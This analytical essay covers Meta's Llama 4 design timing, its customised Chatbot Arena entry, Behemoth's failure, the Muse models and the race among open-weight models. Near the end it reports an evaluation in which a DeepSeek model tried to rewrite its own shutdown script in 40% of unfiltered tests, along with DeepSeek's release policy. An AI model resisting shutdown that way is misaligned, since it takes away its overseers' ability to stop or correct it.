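The dates make the account from CNBC's sources hard to accept as it stands. On 29 January, nine days after R1 came out, Zuckerberg told investors that "Llama 4 mini" had finished pretraining and that the larger model was "looking good too" (Willison, 2025). Meta never released a model called mini. If this was Scout under an earlier name, Meta had chosen a mixture of experts for its smallest Llama 4 model before R1 could have influenced the design. CNBC's sources could still be right if mini was a dense model that Meta later dropped.

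The timing is clearer for Behemoth, which probably began pretraining by late January. Meta trained Maverick to imitate Behemoth's predictions, and it computed most of those predictions while Behemoth was in pretraining. A full Behemoth run of 37 million GPU-hours would take about 48 days on 32,000 chips without interruptions. Maverick seems to have been usable as a chatbot by March. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models that month on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Even if Maverick finished pretraining as late as mid-March, a full Behemoth run alongside it would have had to start around 26 January, the day of the war-room report.

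Meta could have shortened this schedule, for example by using a half-trained Behemoth as the teacher. But it would also have needed time to write the new training code and test the design on small models, so a decision made after R1's release would hardly have left enough time. The training data for Scout and Maverick ends in August 2024, which is consistent with an earlier start, though training can begin months after the data is collected.

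DeepSeek may still have influenced the decision earlier, since its mixture-of-experts design had been public since January 2024. The Decoder's account, which describes a debate of more than a year and doesn't mention R1 as the turning point, is therefore more credible than CNBC's.

The war rooms came early enough that they could have affected post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Meta said that during reinforcement learning for Behemoth, it discarded questions with "zero advantage". A model also learns nothing from such questions under DeepSeek's method. But Meta does not name its algorithm, and DeepSeek had published its own algorithm long before R1, so the similarity is at most a hint of influence.

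In its announcement, Meta justified the new architecture only by its efficiency, saying that a mixture of experts gives better quality than a dense model for the same amount of training computation. It mentioned DeepSeek as a rival but did not credit it as a source of ideas. About a year later, a Meta executive gave a franker explanation to the industry newsletter Big Technology. The executive said that Llama 3 had used up all of Meta's longer-term research bets without anyone at the company noticing, and that by the time of Llama 4, Meta was "behind on reasoning, behind on mixture of experts" and behind on other important techniques. This account fits with Meta having argued about the design for a year without doing enough of the research.

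### The model on the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which the organisation LMArena runs, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into scores much like those of chess players. If model A's score is d points higher than model B's, the expected share of votes for A, leaving out ties, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On LMArena, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Meta announced a score of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second overall. LMArena ranked it the best open model, as The Information noted in an article on Llama 4's "rocky debut".

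The score belonged to what Meta called an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, changed its rules and added the downloadable Maverick to the ranking. By 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The magazine warned against reading too much into the rank, since the scores were close and some older models ranked above widely used newer ones.

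heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* is milder than its title. LMArena did not forbid customised models, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the name. But Meta had used the score to advertise a release that did not contain the model, and a label that few readers would understand does not excuse that.

Meta also faced a more serious accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on questions from standard tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, denied it. He attributed the uneven quality users reported to services that had not yet set up the new models properly. The Arena affair is not evidence against his denial, because tailoring a model to voters' tastes does not involve training it on test questions.

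Singh and colleagues also found that LMArena let a few large companies test many versions in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in March, the most of any company, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that read images, for a total of 43. Picking the best score exaggerates quality even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck and the highest has probably had the most.

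To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. The researchers also simulated the effect, but their paper reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

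The margins of error in the repeated test were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ, so Meta could have gained more, but Singh and colleagues could not say how much because they had no access to the private scores. Twenty points of luck could lift a model past several close rivals, though the drop from second to 32nd probably had more to do with the customisation. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had itself felt disadvantaged on the Arena, but the repeated test is simple enough for others to check.

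In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta to launch a start-up, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's account of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His claim casts doubt on Meta's other published scores as well as its Arena result. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, but he had said that he'd had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama. He may have learned this from colleagues, or he may have been repeating in stronger words what was already public.

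### Behemoth's failure

Meta had announced that Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve it enough. According to *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025), Fortune's summary of that report, Meta had first moved the release to June and now expected it in the "fall or later". Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. Meta had not publicly promised a date, and it never released the model.

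The most detailed diagnosis is in *Meta Superintelligence* (2025), which Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou wrote for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They present it as their own belief and do not name their sources. They think one mistake was in how Behemoth handled earlier parts of a text. To save memory, many of its layers divided the text into fixed blocks, and a token at the start of a block had no access to the previous block. Too few layers had access to the whole text. This is a serious handicap for reasoning models, which write long chains of steps, once a chain crosses a block boundary.

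They also blame the routing. Usually each token goes to the experts that score highest for it. Behemoth began with the reverse, in which each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. Every expert receives

tokens per expert = experts per token × tokens / number of experts

With 128,000 tokens, 16 experts and one expert per token, each expert takes 8,000 tokens. The workload is perfectly balanced, so V3's balancing adjustments are unnecessary. This method causes trouble when the model is in use, because the model then writes one token at a time and the experts can choose only among the few tokens being written for different users at that moment. Patel and colleagues believe that Meta switched to the usual routing partway through the run, and that this left Behemoth worse than if it had used that routing from the start. PyTorch's *MetaShuffling* confirms that the released models use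 the usual routing, but this does not prove that Behemoth switched mid-run.

Meta also reportedly switched during the training run from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by its own crawler, and had trouble cleaning them and removing duplicates. It adopted some design choices without testing them properly, and nobody had the authority to decide between competing research plans. If this is right, Behemoth's problems came less from copying DeepSeek than from untested departures from methods that DeepSeek and others had shown to work.

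### Why Llama 4 disappointed

Maverick was a respectable model by Meta's own figures, beating Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with one twenty-fourth of the active parameters. Meta rated it about level with an updated V3 in reasoning and coding. But Zuckerberg had said that Llama 4 would lead the field. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called it a "disappointment" in January 2026. He said that it "didn't have a point of view" and "wasn't amazing at anything", according to *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'* (Gairola, 2026), which took the remarks from the reporter Alex Heath. Bosworth had some reason to be harsh, since he was praising Llama 4's successor in the same conversation.

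The test scores suggest that weak post-training was not the cause, though it seems an obvious suspect because customers use a model only after that stage. Meta and DeepSeek both tested the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, but Meta measured 61.6% and DeepSeek 52.8%. Their scores for other models are therefore not directly comparable either. It is fairer to compare how much each company's new model improved on Llama 3.1 405B in that company's own tests.

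| Pretrained model's gain over Llama 3.1 405B, in percentage points | Maverick (Meta's tests) | V3 (DeepSeek's tests) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder questions | +1.3 | +11.6 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | +7.7 | +12.6 |
| MBPP, short programs | +3.2 | +7.0 |

DeepSeek's low score for Llama makes V3 look better by comparison, and V3 has more than twice Maverick's active parameters. Even so, before post-training Maverick scored barely higher on knowledge tests than a model released nine months earlier. After post-training it led that model by 7 points on MMLU-Pro and by 21 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Unless LeCun's remark applies to these figures, post-training was one of the better parts of Llama 4, and much of the weakness came from pretraining. This fits the problems with data and design that Patel and colleagues describe.

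The lack of a reasoning model mattered at least as much. R1 had caused the alarm in January, but Meta compared Maverick with V3 instead. Meta had no equivalent to R1, since a reasoning version of Llama 4 was still to come, according to heise online's *Llama 4*. Scout's 10-million-token input limit was a poor substitute. Meta had trained Scout on inputs of at most 256,000 tokens and relied on its design to handle inputs about 40 times longer. The Decoder found that both Scout and Maverick struggled with long texts.

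The dates count against the theory that Meta rushed through a redesign of Llama 4 after R1 was released. It is more plausible that Meta hurried in other ways. It was building its first mixture-of-experts model with too little research behind it, and The Information thought the company might also have rushed the release.

Poor management could explain all of this, but those who say so disagree about what was wrong. LeCun complained that Meta's product teams had picked only safe and proven ideas, while Patel and colleagues describe a team that put unproven ideas into its largest model. Both could be true if Meta avoided new techniques for too long and then adopted several at once, which is roughly what the executive told Big Technology. The executives who blamed the Llama team in May 2025 were not neutral, because they had approved its plans and budget.

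According to LeCun, Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group. By June, Zuckerberg was recruiting for a new laboratory to replace it.

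## Meta's turn to closed models and its return to open ones, June 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang had said in January that DeepSeek was hiding 50,000 banned chips. He and Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rival laboratories. Some pay packages reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

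CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (December 2025), based largely on anonymous sources, describes the laboratory's first months. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, no longer oversaw AI. Wang's core team, TBD Lab, worked near Zuckerberg's office and stayed off the internal network where Meta's employees usually shared their work. The team was building a successor to Llama under the codename Avocado. The sources said that Avocado might be a closed model, which outsiders could not download and could use only through Meta's services.

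### The complaint about DeepSeek and Llama

According to CNBC, some people at Meta were upset that R1 "incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture". They took this as a sign that open release was risky and as a reason to change strategy.

This is mostly wrong as a description of R1. R1 uses V3's mixture-of-experts architecture, while every Llama that Meta had released by then was dense. The two families share some standard components, but both companies took those from earlier published research. Meta borrowed more clearly from DeepSeek when it gave Llama 4 a shared expert like V3's.

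The complaint does fit the two Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. But Meta's licence allowed such models, though not their names, and DeepSeek made them after finishing R1. Someone at Meta may have confused them with R1 because their names begin with "DeepSeek-R1".

Keeping Llama's parameters secret would have prevented those two models but not R1. It also would not have hidden the architecture, which Meta had described in its papers. To protect the architecture, Meta would have had to stop publishing its research as well.

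CNBC's sources called the failure of Llama 4 a significant catalyst for Zuckerberg's turn to closed models, and said the new leaders of Meta's AI laboratory favoured a proprietary model. Zuckerberg had cited safety in July 2025, saying Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". DeepSeek probably also weakened the commercial case for openness by giving developers a free alternative to Llama.

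### Muse Spark, closed and then open

Meta released Muse Spark, presumably the model previously called Avocado, on 8 April 2026. It was the company's first reasoning model, released almost fifteen months after R1. At first it was available only in Meta's own products and in a private preview for selected partners. Kahn pointed out that this made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

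By Meta's figures, the model was competitive but not the best. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 92.7% to 94.3%. Meta admitted that it was behind in coding and long autonomous tasks.

Meta also said its rebuilt training methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. If Maverick's final training run cost about $4.8 million, as estimated without counting Behemoth, an equivalent model would now cost less than $0.5 million. If Meta's claim is right, it had achieved the kind of saving the war rooms reportedly sought.

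Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Meta trained it by distillation from the closed Muse Spark, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), and released it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few restrictions. Artificial Analysis gave it 35 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, against 14 for Maverick, which has 13 times as many parameters (*Muse Glimmer*, 2026). But within a week Qwen 3.8 27B, a slightly smaller open model from Alibaba, had scored 52.

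Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion (about 5%) for each token, almost the same proportion as in DeepSeek-V3. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) stresses that the model runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory.

Some arithmetic shows why that takes a mixture of experts. At one byte per parameter, the model occupies 816 of the two machines' 1,024 gigabytes. To produce a token, the computers must read all the active parameters from memory, at up to 1.2 trillion bytes per second:

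1,200 gigabytes per second / 42 gigabytes per token ≈ 29 tokens per second

This is an upper limit that assumes the two machines work one after the other. A dense model of the same size would have to read all 816 gigabytes for each token, so it could produce at most about 1.5 tokens per second.

According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the released model was more likely the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on the index by about one point. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) supports this. Some observers suspected that it was a newer model that Meta had damaged with safety training, because the release came after the closed Muse Spark 1.3. The extra training matters because people who run a downloaded model can leave out the filters that a company puts around its own service.

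The licence is stricter than Glimmer's. According to Lambert's summary, products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of prohibited uses, and companies with monthly revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement with Meta. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on them. Lambert expects many users to ignore the rules and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. DeepSeek still releases its weights mainly under the much looser MIT License.

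Meta also kept its best models closed. Three days before Muse Spark Open, it announced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Lambert ranks close to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. In the Llama years Meta had given away the best language model it had finished, but by October 2026 it was giving away an older one.

### Who leads in open weights

In January 2025 the best open models from China and the United States were about level, except in reasoning, where R1 led. By the summer of 2026, models from several Chinese companies were well ahead of every American open model. The table gives their scores on the Intelligence Index in July and August.

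| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (closed until October) | Meta | 816 billion | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | 753 billion | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 1.7 trillion | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion | 52 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | 35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 400 billion | 14 |

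The figures for GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen come from *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026). Artificial Analysis revises the index often, and GLM-5.2 had scored only 51 in July, so Kimi K3 may have been a little further ahead of Muse Spark 1.2 than the table shows.

K3, released on 16 July, came closest to repeating R1's feat. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that only two models scored higher, one from Anthropic at 60 and one from OpenAI at 59. But K3 undercut its American rivals by much less than DeepSeek had in January 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost an average of $0.94 per task on the index, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. K3 also gave false answers more often than its predecessor when it lacked the relevant knowledge, with a hallucination rate of 51%,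 up from 39%.

The reaction in the United States focused less on chip stocks than on how close Chinese laboratories had come and how they had done it. Nolan described the models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". Anthropic was already arguing for tighter export controls on the day K3 appeared, and K3 must have made that argument more persuasive.

Lambert wrote on 17 October that Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection, had cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models "roughly by half". Without them, he counted more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than the best Western one. He placed Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind Kimi K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. He qualified this with "in many ways", so it is an informed judgement, not a measurement. He also observed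 that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, so Meta would benefit a good deal from being close behind.

The estimate was soon out of date. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and posted its weights on 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). K3.1 Pro scored 46 on a new version of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October. The best models whose weights were already public, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both scored 32. If Artificial Analysis tested Muse Spark Open, Meta's model is at least 14 points behind Moonshot's.

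The same revision complicates the comparison with closed models. K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version. On the new one it was 12 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, although neither model had changed. The new index relies more on private questions, which developers cannot train on, so the older public tests may have overstated open models' abilities. The new tests may also cover more of what these models do badly. K3.1 Pro scored 34% on scientific research tasks, against 63% for the best closed model, but it led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test.

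DeepSeek is still near the top of the field it upset, but no longer leads it. China's position may also be less secure than it looks from the scores. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's next model from November into 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases. Such delays would be better evidence about export controls than V3 was.

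### Cheaper training, larger budgets

Meta's planned spending kept rising. On the January 2025 call, it forecast capital expenditure of $60–65 billion for the year, and by October it had raised the forecast to $70–72 billion. Its forecast for 2026 is $130–145 billion, more than twice the original forecast for 2025.

The investors who sold Nvidia's shares because they feared "peak spending" were therefore wrong about Meta, at least for these two years. They were also wrong about Nvidia, whose revenue was growing by 62% a year in November 2025, according to CNBC.

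The Jevons explanation, that cheap training caused the increase, is harder to establish. Meta was already planning to spend heavily before most investors had heard of DeepSeek, and nobody can know what it would have spent without V3. Zuckerberg's two reasons from January 2025, reasoning models and billions of users, still apply. He added another in an August 2026 essay, writing that a laboratory will fall behind unless it gives its AI systems substantial computing power to improve themselves, and that it must also build enough to keep most of its computing power working for ordinary users. None of these reasons depends much on the cost of training one model. Rivalry alone could also explain the budget, because a company that learns to train ten times more efficiently gains no lead if its competitors do the same and spend more.

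### Distillation and the release of powerful models

Zuckerberg published his essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on the same day as Glimmer's release. He argues that the main danger of very capable AI is that a few companies or governments will control it, and that wide distribution lets people check one another's power. He reasons that if only one person had an AI that could break into computer systems, nobody else would be safe, but if everyone had one, defenders could use it to repair their systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that a Meta model had hacked another company only days before. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has tried to destroy Meta's advertising business, said that it "unfortunately" had to agree with him about open source.

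Zuckerberg wants to keep controls on chip exports to China, which he says have worked, but he objects to restrictions on data and on foreign models. He argues that American laboratories face many rules about training data that foreign ones do not, which gives foreign open models an advantage, and that banning those models would only leave Americans with worse ones. He also defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

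Meta's own record gives little support to this explanation. People inside and outside the company blamed Llama 4's weakness on neglected research, untested designs and bad management, not on American rules about data. The defence of distillation is also hard to reconcile with the licence for Muse Spark Open, which extends Meta's conditions to anything the model writes. Because Meta was trying to catch up, it had more to gain than OpenAI or Anthropic from a right to learn from other companies' models.

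Those companies argue that distillation lets a rival skip much of the expense of research. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation. In October Anthropic alleged that customers were extracting its models' reasoning on an industrial scale, and introduced technical defences, such as stopping users from editing conversation records.

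Congress has taken up the same complaint. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, described a proposal for federal guidance on countering such campaigns. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argued for a stronger bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and for trade sanctions on the Chinese laboratories involved. She reasoned that a longer American lead would leave more time to make AI safe. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that the government had imposed no such sanctions by mid-October.

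Hansen defines distillation as something companies do through false accounts, but this describes only an abuse of the technique. Meta used distillation on its own model to make Glimmer. A sensible rule would have to separate the technique from its abuse.

The dispute is largely about how much of China's progress comes from American models. A joint report in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that "much" of the apparent progress comes from them. The V3 and R1 papers give only limited support for this in DeepSeek's case. The OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's web data may have improved V3, but limits on distillation could not have removed the savings that came from its design. Such limits might do more against newer models, if those depend more on copied reasoning.

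The committee also found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance buyers wanted, and its first recommendation was to build one. It published both five weeks after Muse Spark Open came out. Zuckerberg also wants American open models to win. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

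Other critics worry about open release itself, whichever country it comes from, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded. DeepSeek has now accepted part of this argument. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy under which it must approve the release of a model's weights separately from its use in DeepSeek's own service. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), DeepSeek would test each model it planned to open without the service's safeguards, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would then assign one of three levels:

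| Level | Ability in the risk area | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open model | DeepSeek may release the weights after routine evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the frontier | DeepSeek must first analyse how close the model comes to set danger limits |
| L3 | At or above the leading models of any kind | No release of weights unless that analysis shows an ample safety margin |

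In an evaluation by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The missing safeguards matter because the higher rate applies to anyone who downloads the model and runs it without filters.

A weakness of the levels is that they measure a model against its competitors. L1 makes sense because a model weaker than one already available adds little danger. But whenever any company releases a stronger open model, DeepSeek could release a more capable model under L1, even if the world has become no better at coping with such models. DeepSeek would also judge the safety margin itself. Meta has a similar arrangement, though its board of directors is to approve the criteria and review each release.

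It isn't certain that DeepSeek's policy is in force. By 4 December, Guancha found, the document had disappeared from the company's website.
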